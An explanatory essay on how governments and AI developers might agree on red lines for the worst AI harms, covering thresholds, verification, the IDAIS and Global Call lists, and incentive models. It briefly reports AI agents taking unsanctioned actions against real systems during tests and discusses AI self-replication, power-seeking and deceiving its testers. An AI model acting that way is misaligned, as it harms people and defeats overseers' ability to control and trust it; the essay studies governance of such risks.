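# Agreeing on which AI behaviours count as the worst harms: the problem of global consensus on guardrails

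## What has to be agreed before a limit can be set

A guardrail is any rule or technical measure meant to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system or its users from causing a given harm. The strictest guardrails, called red lines, prohibit a use, capability or behaviour of AI that their supporters consider unacceptable in all circumstances. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms build into many products. The companies that train the most capable of these models are called frontier developers.

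Governments and frontier developers both say that some things should never be allowed, but they have no common list of what those things are. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a text in Paris that calls for evaluations of malicious use and of loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions. Such texts are soft law, meaning guidance, codes and declarations that state expectations without legal penalties. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that in the same month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027.

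### Four meanings of "agreement"

A government, a developer and a campaigner could all sign the statement "AI must not help make biological weapons" and still have agreed on very little. It identifies an area of harm but does not define the forbidden conduct, set a threshold or establish who checks compliance.

Naming an area of harm is the easy part of setting a limit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement by the end of 2026, lists weapons of mass destruction among its examples but declines to endorse any particular red line. That is sensible for a campaign, but a regulator could not enforce a list of examples.

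For limits on conduct, the difficulty is defining "help". A student who asks how a virus enters a cell is getting help with something a weapon-maker would also need to know. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, concedes that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. A civil-society essay on an OECD website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, offers a tighter wording, under which a system would never give an unauthorised user detailed, actionable assistance associated with real bioweapons processes. Somebody still has to decide who counts as authorised and how much detail is too much.

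The essay's method is to mark out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. This is faster for some harms than for others. Self-replication, in which a system copies itself without human approval, consists of specific acts that an engineer can identify. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, because a system that obtains more computing power to finish a harmless job has also gained a kind of power.

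Without prior agreement, parties write rules that don't match. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and finds four different approaches to loss of control. Ethics texts in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans. New South Wales, in Australia, looks for limits on self-replication and for real-time kill switches, while Indian guidelines require human approval of critical autonomous actions. The European Union's code of practice imposes a procedural duty not to proceed, and no two of the four approaches share a threshold or a trigger.

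A threshold is the measured point at which a capability, behaviour or harm counts as crossing a limit. For biological weapons, the measure is usually uplift. CBRN uplift is help from an AI system that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain. Many developers publish a frontier safety policy that sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) complain that current thresholds are mostly verbal. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but gives no number that anyone could enforce consistently.

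Before setting a limit on how much a model may add to a risk, the parties have to agree on a baseline to measure from. Suppose 2 in 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory step with a search engine alone, 5 in 100 with last year's models, which are already on the market, and 6 in 100 with a new model. The new model triples the success rate of the search engine, an increase of four percentage points, but adds only one point to that of last year's models. Developers do not share a baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

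Thresholds also differ in what they measure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates compute thresholds, capability thresholds and risk thresholds. Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest to measure. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a proposed international band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, paired with demonstrated capabilities. Compute alone doesn't show what a model can do in a field such as virology. A capability test comes closer to measuring risk, but Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also requires a person with a motive and a target with weak defences.

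A risk threshold would measure what people actually fear, namely how likely a harm is and how bad. It needs a figure for severity, and the published figures are far apart:

- California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, defines catastrophic risk by events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, in the summary that Jackson and colleagues give.
- One developer's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, puts "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
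- For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

The survey's definition sets a death threshold 20,000 times California's, but a financial threshold only 100 times California's. The definitions therefore differ in scale and also, presumably unintentionally, in how many dollars of damage they treat as equivalent to one death.

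A precise limit can miss the danger it is meant to prevent. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. The participant was talking about runaway AI research, but the same problem arises in biology. A rule that no released model may score above 60 per cent on a given virology test is clear, but a model that scores 55 per cent might still help an attacker.

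The last thing to agree on is who verifies compliance. Verification means that someone other than the party bound by the limit checks that the party is keeping to it. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), calls for governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds, and for domestic regulators to adopt globally aligned requirements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed "embedded evaluators" for AI companies. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos asks how they would be selected, and objects that companies which profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks.

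In 56 per cent of the 127 existing prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded, the drafters did not specify who would detect a breach. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have an evaluation body, but only the EU has given its body the power to act on what it finds. In biology, publishing the full test with its answers would reveal some of the information that the limit is meant to withhold.

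### What a prohibition can target

Defining the conduct includes choosing what the ban applies to. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions into those on uses, capabilities and outcomes, while Russell and his co-authors work with uses and behaviours, which makes four kinds in total.

| The ban applies to | Plain example | Biological-weapons version | When an authority can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
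| A use: something people do with an AI system | No city may score its citizens with AI | Nobody may plan a biological attack with AI | After the misconduct |
| A capability: something a system is able to do, whether or not anyone has used it so | No company may release a model able to take over a power grid | No company may release a model able to guide a novice to a working pathogen | Before release, by testing |
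| A behaviour: something a system does by its own action | No system may copy itself without permission | Every system must refuse weapons assistance, even under instruction | Partly before release, through design rules and tests; partly after a breach |
| An outcome: a stated harmful result, whatever the design or intent | No hospital AI may cause a patient's death | No AI system may contribute to a deliberate outbreak | After the harm, through incident reports and liability |

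The last column matters more for some harms than for others. If a city scores its citizens, a court can order it to stop and to delete the scores. If somebody uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack and carries it out, a court can only imprison them after people have died. This is the main argument for capability bans in biology. But a capability ban also takes the tool away from vaccine researchers, and it depends entirely on the quality of the tests. A behaviour ban is the compromise, since the model may have the knowledge but must refuse to share it. That works only as long as users fail to persuade the model to answer.

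Harm can also occur during testing before release. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests.

Outcome bans need a definition of the event that triggers them. Schwab and colleagues use the OECD's definition of a serious incident. It covers death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious violations of human rights or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; and serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

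### Same facts, different order

Even if negotiators did all of this for one harm, they would still have to decide which harms deserve the effort, and two people who agree on every fact can rank the harms differently.

Consider two invented harms. Harm A has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of killing 1,000,000 people. Harm B is certain to kill 2,000 people every year. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number of dead:

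- Harm A: 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year
- Harm B: 1 × 2,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year

B ranks as worse than A by two to one on expected deaths, but A ranks as worse by five hundred to one on the worst case. Neither ranking is mistaken. Someone who ranks by expected deaths counts a death from a common harm the same as a death from a spectacular one. Someone who ranks by the worst case may reply that a million deaths in one year are worse than 2,000 deaths a year for five centuries, because that many deaths at once could bring down the hospitals and governments that survivors depend on.

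Better evidence would help settle only the first ranking. The expected deaths are equal if A's yearly chance is 1 in 500, so a higher estimate would reverse that ranking. Experience is a poor guide because over ten years B kills 20,000 people, while A has about a 99 per cent chance of killing nobody. The person who worried about A will probably look foolish whether or not the estimate was right.

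One harm may also be judged worse than another because it is harder to reverse. Suppose B comes from a product that a regulator can withdraw, and A from a pathogen that nobody can recall. If the regulator delays over B, more people die each year but the product can still be withdrawn, whereas after A there may be no remedy. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a non-binding method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, uses scale, scope, probability and reversibility. Listing these criteria does not settle how much weight each should get.

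Two governments that both rank harms by expected deaths can still disagree about which is worse if each counts only its own citizens. Suppose A's victims would be spread evenly over the world, while B's would all live in one country. If that country and another each hold a twentieth of the world's population, the first government might expect 50 deaths a year from A and 2,000 from B, so it would rank B as worse. The second would expect 50 from A and none from B, so it would rank A as worse.

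Governments are divided in a similar way. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, observes that states agree that AI poses risks but see those risks very differently, with the main divide between the developed and developing worlds. An opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), argues that countries in Africa and the wider Global South mostly consume frontier models rather than produce them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the risks from fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and disrupted work. Similarly, the experts in the MIT survey judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers and governing bodies most responsible.

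A single panel of experts can produce two different lists of the worst risks, so a diplomat who wants to adopt "the experts' top five" has to specify which list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, over the next five years with no new safeguards, the experts it surveyed expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. It also lists the five risks that the experts still gave a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe after pragmatic mitigation. This second list drops competitive dynamics and false information, and adds environmental harm as well as inequality and unemployment. The lists differ in both measure and scenario, so comparing them cannot show which of the two changed the ranking. All of these figures are judgements, not measurements.

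### Whether agreement has to come first

Much AI diplomacy assumes that states and companies must agree on the worst harms before anyone can set a limit. International bodies often work that way. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg that critics fault the UN for waiting for sufficient consensus among its members, although she thinks it moved early on AI.

Agreeing before a limit is set could mean agreeing on the field, the conduct, the threshold or who checks compliance. Governments do not always settle these in order. Schwab and colleagues show that the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada built up the capacity to test models before they placed any duty on developers. These governments had therefore chosen who would check compliance before they had set a limit.

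There are three competing responses to the idea that limits require prior agreement. Some people accept it and want governments to begin with a short list of prohibitions that even rivals share an interest in. Others reject it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid global progress may become feasible only in a crisis, and a consultant's column in Observer, *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), urges companies to write limits into their contracts now, without waiting for a shared definition of an AI incident. A third group objects that a short list drawn up around catastrophes leaves out other grave harms.

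## The case for agreeing first on a short list of prohibitions

People who want a short list of prohibitions first hope governments can agree on that much, though they don't expect a broader agreement soon on how the world should use AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), argued in remarks in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) that nations that cannot settle what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do."

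Supporters argue that some AI harms would cross borders and could not be reversed, so punishing someone afterwards would achieve little. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* accepts that fines, liability and criminal penalties may deal with some harms, but not with an irreversible loss of human control. Supporters also appeal to self-interest, since two governments that distrust each other on trade and territory would both suffer from an engineered pandemic. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", which is an advantage here, although diplomats usually use the phrase as a complaint.

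### Five lines from Beijing

Scientists had drafted a list of this kind before the campaign began. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers, held its second session in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* lists 24 signatories. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs; and UK government officials.

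The statement from IDAIS has five lines, which the signatories meant to extend at later meetings:

- Replication or improvement: an AI system should be unable to copy itself, or make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Power-seeking: no system should act to unduly increase its own power and influence.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
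- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

Enforcing the other prohibitions depends on the one against deception. Regulators would rely on tests to find out whether a model can help with a weapon or copy itself, and they could not trust the results if the model could fool its testers.

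Four of the five lines depend on a word of degree: "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". The line on replication depends on whether a person approved and assisted. Companies that use AI to help build their next models comply with it as long as engineers approve and assist the work, but the signatories did not say how much human involvement is required.

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems will not cross a red line. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Their main sanction is that a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. That could persuade a reluctant government, but only if the countries with large markets had already agreed on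 the standard.

The group has since turned to specific dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes a fifth session that set priorities for addressing cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to the declaration, current developments in cybersecurity are a warning about biology and loss of control.

### The Global Call and its deadline

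CeSIA and The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people and 50 organisations signed at the start, and the campaign later counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Fifteen signatories have won a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award. Some signatories work for frontier developers, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

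The campaign also lists 11 former heads of state and ministers. Because they have left office, they can lend the cause their prestige but cannot commit a government to it.

Although the organisers endorse no particular line, they give ten examples. Six concern what people do with AI:

- handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
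- deploying systems that pass themselves off as human
- generating child sexual abuse material, or drawing minors into hidden or manipulative interactions
- manipulating large populations with systems that persuade better than human experts

The organisers classify the other four as behaviours, although most of them are bans on capabilities. They cover the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, the deployment of systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

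After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months. They report that the same six domains came up "independently" at every one: children's safety, mass manipulation, lethal autonomous weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, CBRN uplift and loss of control. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds, because people who accept an invitation from a red-lines campaign have probably read its call, which already mentions engineered pandemics, the manipulation of children and the loss of human control. The workshops also brought together people willing to discuss prohibitions, so the results would not reflect the views of a government that rejects the whole idea.

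The call is for governments to have an international agreement in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' own timetable aimed only to start negotiations by then. They hoped that states would endorse some first lines at the AI summit in India in February, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva would define a set in July. By December, they hoped, either somebody would bring a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would launch treaty talks.

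Governments had not reached the agreement by late November 2026, and there was little sign of the negotiations. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still asking for agreed lines in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, with the support of 22 political leaders. The text is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

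That text contains more proposals for testing, common standards and incident reports than for prohibitions. Its most ambitious clause is a call for states to explore an institution that could convene them "when capability thresholds are crossed", but it does not specify the thresholds (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*). On 23 November, António Guterres asked states to develop the multilateral framework he wants "within the next year" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026), a deadline almost a year after the campaign's date.

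A missed deadline is awkward for advocates who argue mainly that governments can agree on a short list quickly, but it doesn't refute the case for having one.

### Three tests for a good red line

Stuart Russell and his co-authors propose three tests for choosing what goes on the list in their article for the World Economic Forum. A red line should be clear, with the forbidden behaviour well defined and measurable. It should be obviously unacceptable, so that a violation is a severe harm by society's ordinary norms. And it should be universal, applying equally across contexts, countries and times.

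They apply the tests to nine candidates and concede that some fail. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between jurisdictions. Countries also protect different groups from discrimination, so a ban on "discriminatory actions" would mean different things in different countries. Even their prohibition on physical attacks on people may exempt authorised military use, so it is not fully universal.

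The tests often conflict. Self-replication does well on clarity, but someone new to the subject may not see why copying a program is a serious act. Helping to build a biological weapon is obviously wrong, but "help" is hard to define. An engineer who cared most about clarity would put self-replication first, while a diplomat who needed public support would start with weapons. Generating child sexual abuse material probably comes closest to passing all three tests, and it appears in the Global Call but not among the five lines from Beijing.

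Russell and his co-authors add that a red line must be hard to comply with if it is to improve safety engineering, so that developers need more than a simple filter on a model's output. This makes it harder to draw up a list that everyone can accept, because companies and governments will most readily sign prohibitions that are easy to comply with.

### What 76 experts agreed on in London

The most detailed record of people trying to draw up such a list comes from the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London on 4 December 2025 as one of the campaign's six workshops. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a closed session there with 76 experts from 16 countries. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included staff of national AI safety institutes and frontier developers.

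The participants worked in facilitated groups. They named risks that nobody should ever permit, then considered whether each possible line was politically feasible, measurable and clear. The organisers transcribed and anonymised the discussions and sorted the results into seven domains:

- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control
- CBRN threats
- offensive cyber capabilities
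- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

This list includes all six of the campaign's domains, with manipulation and children's safety under one heading. It also includes critical infrastructure and human rights, which are not on the campaign's list. A list of what comes up at every meeting will be shorter than the list from any one meeting, and what it leaves out may still be grave. Participants expected red lines based on human rights to have limited reach because some states are not democratic.

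The report states that its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants" but are ideas that "gathered notable support". The distinction matters because the lines vary widely in ambition. Few people would defend letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon. But participants also discussed an outright ban on models that update their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in real time, and a ban on releasing any system that can induce romantic attachment on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy. A company might accept the first prohibition immediately but oppose the other two for years. The groups also recorded disputes over definitions and proof in several domains.

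The participants leaned towards agreeing on a list first. They widely agreed that durable enforcement could begin only after governments had set red lines and some basic commitments, building on the pledges companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. They thought any universal red line on loss of control would first require coordination between the United States and China.

But they also broadly agreed that nobody should wait for an ambitious treaty. They preferred to work through existing coalitions, procurement rules and sector regulations, and several wanted to extend existing weapons conventions to AI through court rulings instead of negotiating new texts that might be weaker. A group of governments could therefore agree on what to prohibit, and each could then write those prohibitions into its existing law without first signing a treaty.

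### Why a definition comes before a duty

The main argument for settling the list first is about dependence, and it runs as follows:

1. A duty to stop, to report or to admit inspectors applies when a stated event happens.
2. Nobody can tell whether the event has happened until somebody has defined it.
3. The worst AI harms cross borders, and a developer under a strict definition may lose business to a rival under a loose one.
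4. So governments need a common definition before the duties can protect anyone.
5. They cannot define everything together, so they should begin with the few harms that all of them want to avoid.

The best evidence for the first two steps comes from research on incident reporting. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten real incidents and to altered versions of those incidents. Of the ten real incidents, five qualified for international coordination, two qualified for a lower-level alert and three required no response.

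The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used an AI coding tool, but badly where harm built up through many small interactions. Gomez and colleagues trace the failures to three layers, each depending on the one before: data (what anyone can observe), definitions (what counts as an incident and how to score the harm), and triggers (the thresholds that set off a duty). If nobody has defined a category of harm, nobody can score it, so it cannot reach a threshold.

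California's law on frontier models shows how much the duty to report depends on the definition of an incident. By the researchers' reading, the theft of a dangerous model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but not what the thieves do next, so it may never learn that it has a duty to report. International health rules avoid this problem for smallpox. Governments have agreed in advance that smallpox always counts, so a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case.

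Separate definitions also make reports impossible to combine. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts each week. Anthropic has measured the "disempowerment potential" of conversations with its model, Claude. These problems overlap, but a regulator could not add the two figures together or use them to tell which product was doing more harm. Gomez and colleagues conclude that work on definitions is a precondition for effective triggers.

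Their study is small. The researchers wrote the criteria and judged the results themselves, and they accept that other assessors might have decided some cases differently. One of them also works at The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call. Still, it is hard to dispute the basic claim that inspectors need a definition of what they are looking for.

The need for data complicates the case for settling the list first. Diplomats could agree on a clear prohibition against something that no company or government can detect, and the rule would have no effect. They need to know what inspectors can observe before they fix the wording.

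A larger difficulty lies between the second step and the fourth. The research shows that somebody has to define an event before anyone can enforce a duty, but it does not show that the whole world has to share the definition. California wrote its own figures. The European Union did not need China's consent to write rules for computer failures at banks, which apply when, for example, an incident affects more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before any international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. The two papers are consistent, and Josephine Schwab and Caio Machado worked on both.

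The case for a *global* list therefore depends on the third step. Supporters say that differing national rules cannot contain a pandemic, and that competition rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions. Some participants at the London session feared that companies would withdraw their products from countries with strict rules. Whether this happens depends on how much a developer gains by continuing while others stop.

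### Two developers and one rule

An invented example shows when a shared definition helps. Two developers, Alder and Birch, have both promised to stop training any model that gives "substantial" help with a biological weapon. Each can restrain itself or race ahead. The table shows Alder's payoff for each outcome, and Birch's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
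| Alder restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Alder races | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both restrain. But Alder gets nothing if it stops alone, so its decision depends on *p*, the chance that Birch restrains too:

- Restraint is worth 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Racing is worth 3 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint pays when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means that *p* must exceed 2/3, or about 67 per cent.

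Suppose Alder believes there is a 90 per cent chance that Birch is willing to keep the promise. If both are sure to read "substantial" the same way, *p* is 0.9. Restraint is then worth 3.6 and racing 2.9, so Alder stops.

Now suppose there is only a 70 per cent chance that Birch reads the word as Alder does, whether or not Birch is willing to restrain itself. If it reads the word differently, it may sincerely believe it is complying while it trains a model that Alder thinks is over the line. The chance that Birch restrains itself in Alder's sense falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Alder's expected payoff is then 2.52 from restraint and 2.63 from racing, so Alder races. Birch makes the same calculation and races too. Both end up with 2 instead of 4, although each was probably willing to stop.

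The case for agreeing on a list first is strongest here, because the outcome can improve without anyone becoming more trustworthy. The definition doesn't have to be perfect either, since with willingness at 90 per cent, restraint is worthwhile once the chance of a shared reading exceeds about 74 per cent. But if willingness were only 60 per cent, even a perfect definition would leave *p* below two-thirds.

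The result also depends on the 3 in the bottom row, which is the payoff for racing alone. Suppose that payoff is 5 instead, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market or gain a military lead. Racing is now worth 5 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be the better choice only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if Alder knew for certain that Birch would stop, it would get 5 by racing and only 4 by stopping too. In that case a shared definition is not enough, and somebody has to enforce the rule.

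The definition still affects how large the penalty has to be. Suppose an inspector catches half of all violations. If both developers read the rule alike, *p* is 0.9 and racing beats restraint by 1.1 points, so deterring Alder takes a fine of more than 2.2 points. With the 70 per cent chance of a shared reading, the gap is 1.37 points and the fine has to exceed 2.74. The inspector would also find it harder to impose, because Birch could honestly say it had understood the rule differently.

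Supporters of the short list assume that, for the worst harms, governments and companies are playing the first game. That is plausible for an AI system that copies itself and escapes human control, since whoever built it would be among the victims. It is much less so for offensive cyber capabilities or autonomous weapons, where anyone who stopped alone would be at a disadvantage and anyone who continued alone could gain an advantage. Participants in London made a similar point about CBRN weapons, whose strategic value gives states a reason not to hold back. A short list that includes both kinds of harm needs agreed wording for every prohibition, and some prohibitions also need inspectors and penalties from the start.

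## The case for acting without a global agreement

Governments can test models, set conditions for buying them and pass their own laws even if they cannot agree on what counts as substantial help with a weapon or who should inspect developers. Some people want governments to start now because they expect this work to lead to common limits. Others, including President Donald Trump, want each country to decide for itself and would consider a global limit a mistake even if everyone could agree on one.

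### How practice could harden into common limits

In *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided* (2026), Cyrus Hodes, founder of AI Safety Connect, which brings together officials, AI companies and civil society, asks whether rivalry between great powers is weakening the institutions that AI summits have begun to build. In Schwab and colleagues' summary of his argument, failures of coordination are structural, and the most realistic way forward is "convergence through practice". Companies' voluntary commitments develop into shared ways of assessing models, then into similar standards, and finally into market expectations. By that stage, a developer that ignores the standard loses customers, a penalty that works much like a legal one.

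Government purchasing could speed this up. A country that cannot license or tax a foreign developer can still refuse to buy from it. If the governments of several large economies asked for the same evidence of safety, developers everywhere would have a reason to produce it. Japan's procurement guideline of June 2026 specifies what evidence a supplier must provide, wherever the supplier built its model. Using procurement to favour domestic suppliers would make national rules diverge, but none of the instruments that Schwab and colleagues examined does this.

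The experts at the Athens Roundtable's London session preferred small steps to waiting for a treaty. The Future Society reports that they suggested model laws for each jurisdiction to adapt, and joint enforcement by the regulators who already handle data protection, consumer protection and competition. They also thought regulators could begin by enforcing the limits that developers set in their own frontier safety policies. A more ambitious proposal was a licensed market for safety audits. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, private certifiers would work out how to test for it, and a developer that failed could lose its licence to operate. Their example of such a system working at scale was UL Solutions, a company that certifies the safety of products.

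But two countries could license the same auditor, set different thresholds and receive opposite verdicts on one model.

The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge proposes "functional equivalence" as a way to tolerate some of these differences. Governments would ask whether a partner's system protects people as well as their own does, even if its rules differ. For example, one country might use state inspectors to test whether a model assists with weapons, while another relies on licensed auditors. Each could accept the other's results if both tests would detect the same dangerous model. This requires much less agreement than a common rulebook, but the two governments cannot judge whether the tests are equivalent until they agree on what a test should detect.

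The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible national rules as a fact to work with, not a failure. Rebecca Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, go further in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026). They want the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing frameworks, and small groups of countries to run joint regulatory trials, as financial regulators already do. They see building on existing practice as a way to reach agreement on the common rules they say the world needs, including independent tests against agreed thresholds before release.

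Some evidence suggests that safety practices can spread without a treaty. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, February 2025) cites new or updated safety frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as one from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. But these practices had barely reached China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that only one Chinese frontier developer, Zhipu, had signed the voluntary commitments that most leading Western companies accepted.

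Governments have also been slow to turn practice into legal duties. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample have provisions in at least three of the four areas of AI governance studied. Yet only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil account for more than half of those. The figures describe the situation in July 2026 and cannot show whether the voluntary provisions will later become binding.

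When regulators leave their guidance vague, companies may also build compliance systems around different interpretations, and these systems become expensive to unify. The best time to align them is therefore early, when governments have the least experience to draw on.

A regulator can make its own rules enforceable without waiting for other jurisdictions. The Dubai International Financial Centre had prohibitions from 2023 but no way to check compliance until it added a certification framework in 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, several other jurisdictions in the sample have laws that would become operational if one missing element of this kind were added.

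### Whether European duties travel with the model

If practice spreads from one place, the European Union is the most likely source, because it has a large market and imposes binding duties on developers. Its data protection law spread through what people call the Brussels Effect. Foreign companies rebuilt their data storage and consent systems to satisfy European rules, and then had no economic reason to run weaker systems elsewhere.

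Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of whether AI rules will do the same. J. Christoph argued in April 2026 that they may not, because a company can sell the same model everywhere but give full risk assessments and disclosures to European customers and only the minimum to others. Running two sets of paperwork is cheap because the company has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part.

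M. V. Iradukunda argued in October 2025 that the EU's code of practice sets a global baseline for the companies that sign it. In this view, the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a company that wanted to drop them outside the EU would have to pay to customise its model for each market.

The two disagree less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, provided that the EU specifies its requirements early enough to influence those models. Reducing a risk in them may require changing the model itself. The two disagree mostly about which duties change the model and which change only its documentation.

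Suppose the EU requires a developer to train its model to refuse detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. Suppose also that keeping those refusals in the version sold elsewhere would cost the developer $30 million a year in lost profit, while maintaining a separate, less restrictive version would cost $50 million. The developer would then sell one model everywhere, and customers in Peru would get the safeguard even though Peru has no law requiring it.

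If the separate version cost only $10 million, the developer would build it and the safeguard would apply only in Europe. If the separate version still cost $50 million but the developer made only $20 million a year in Europe, it would lose less by leaving than by complying.

A legal duty spreads beyond the place that imposes it when obeying it everywhere is cheaper for companies than maintaining two versions, and when the market is worth staying in. A duty to train refusals into a model has a good chance of meeting the first condition. A duty to screen the model's answers with a separate filter has a smaller chance, because an engineer may be able to switch the filter off country by country. A duty to write a risk report has almost no chance. European officials who want their rules to protect people elsewhere therefore have a reason to prefer duties that change the model over duties to report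 on it, although reporting duties are usually easier to agree on.

Chatham House judges that the Brussels Effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Its main evidence is that other governments have turned away from copying European law. Iradukunda's claim is about what companies do with their models, so both could be right. Chatham House also notes that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the code, but warns that a contested, non-binding instrument is vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

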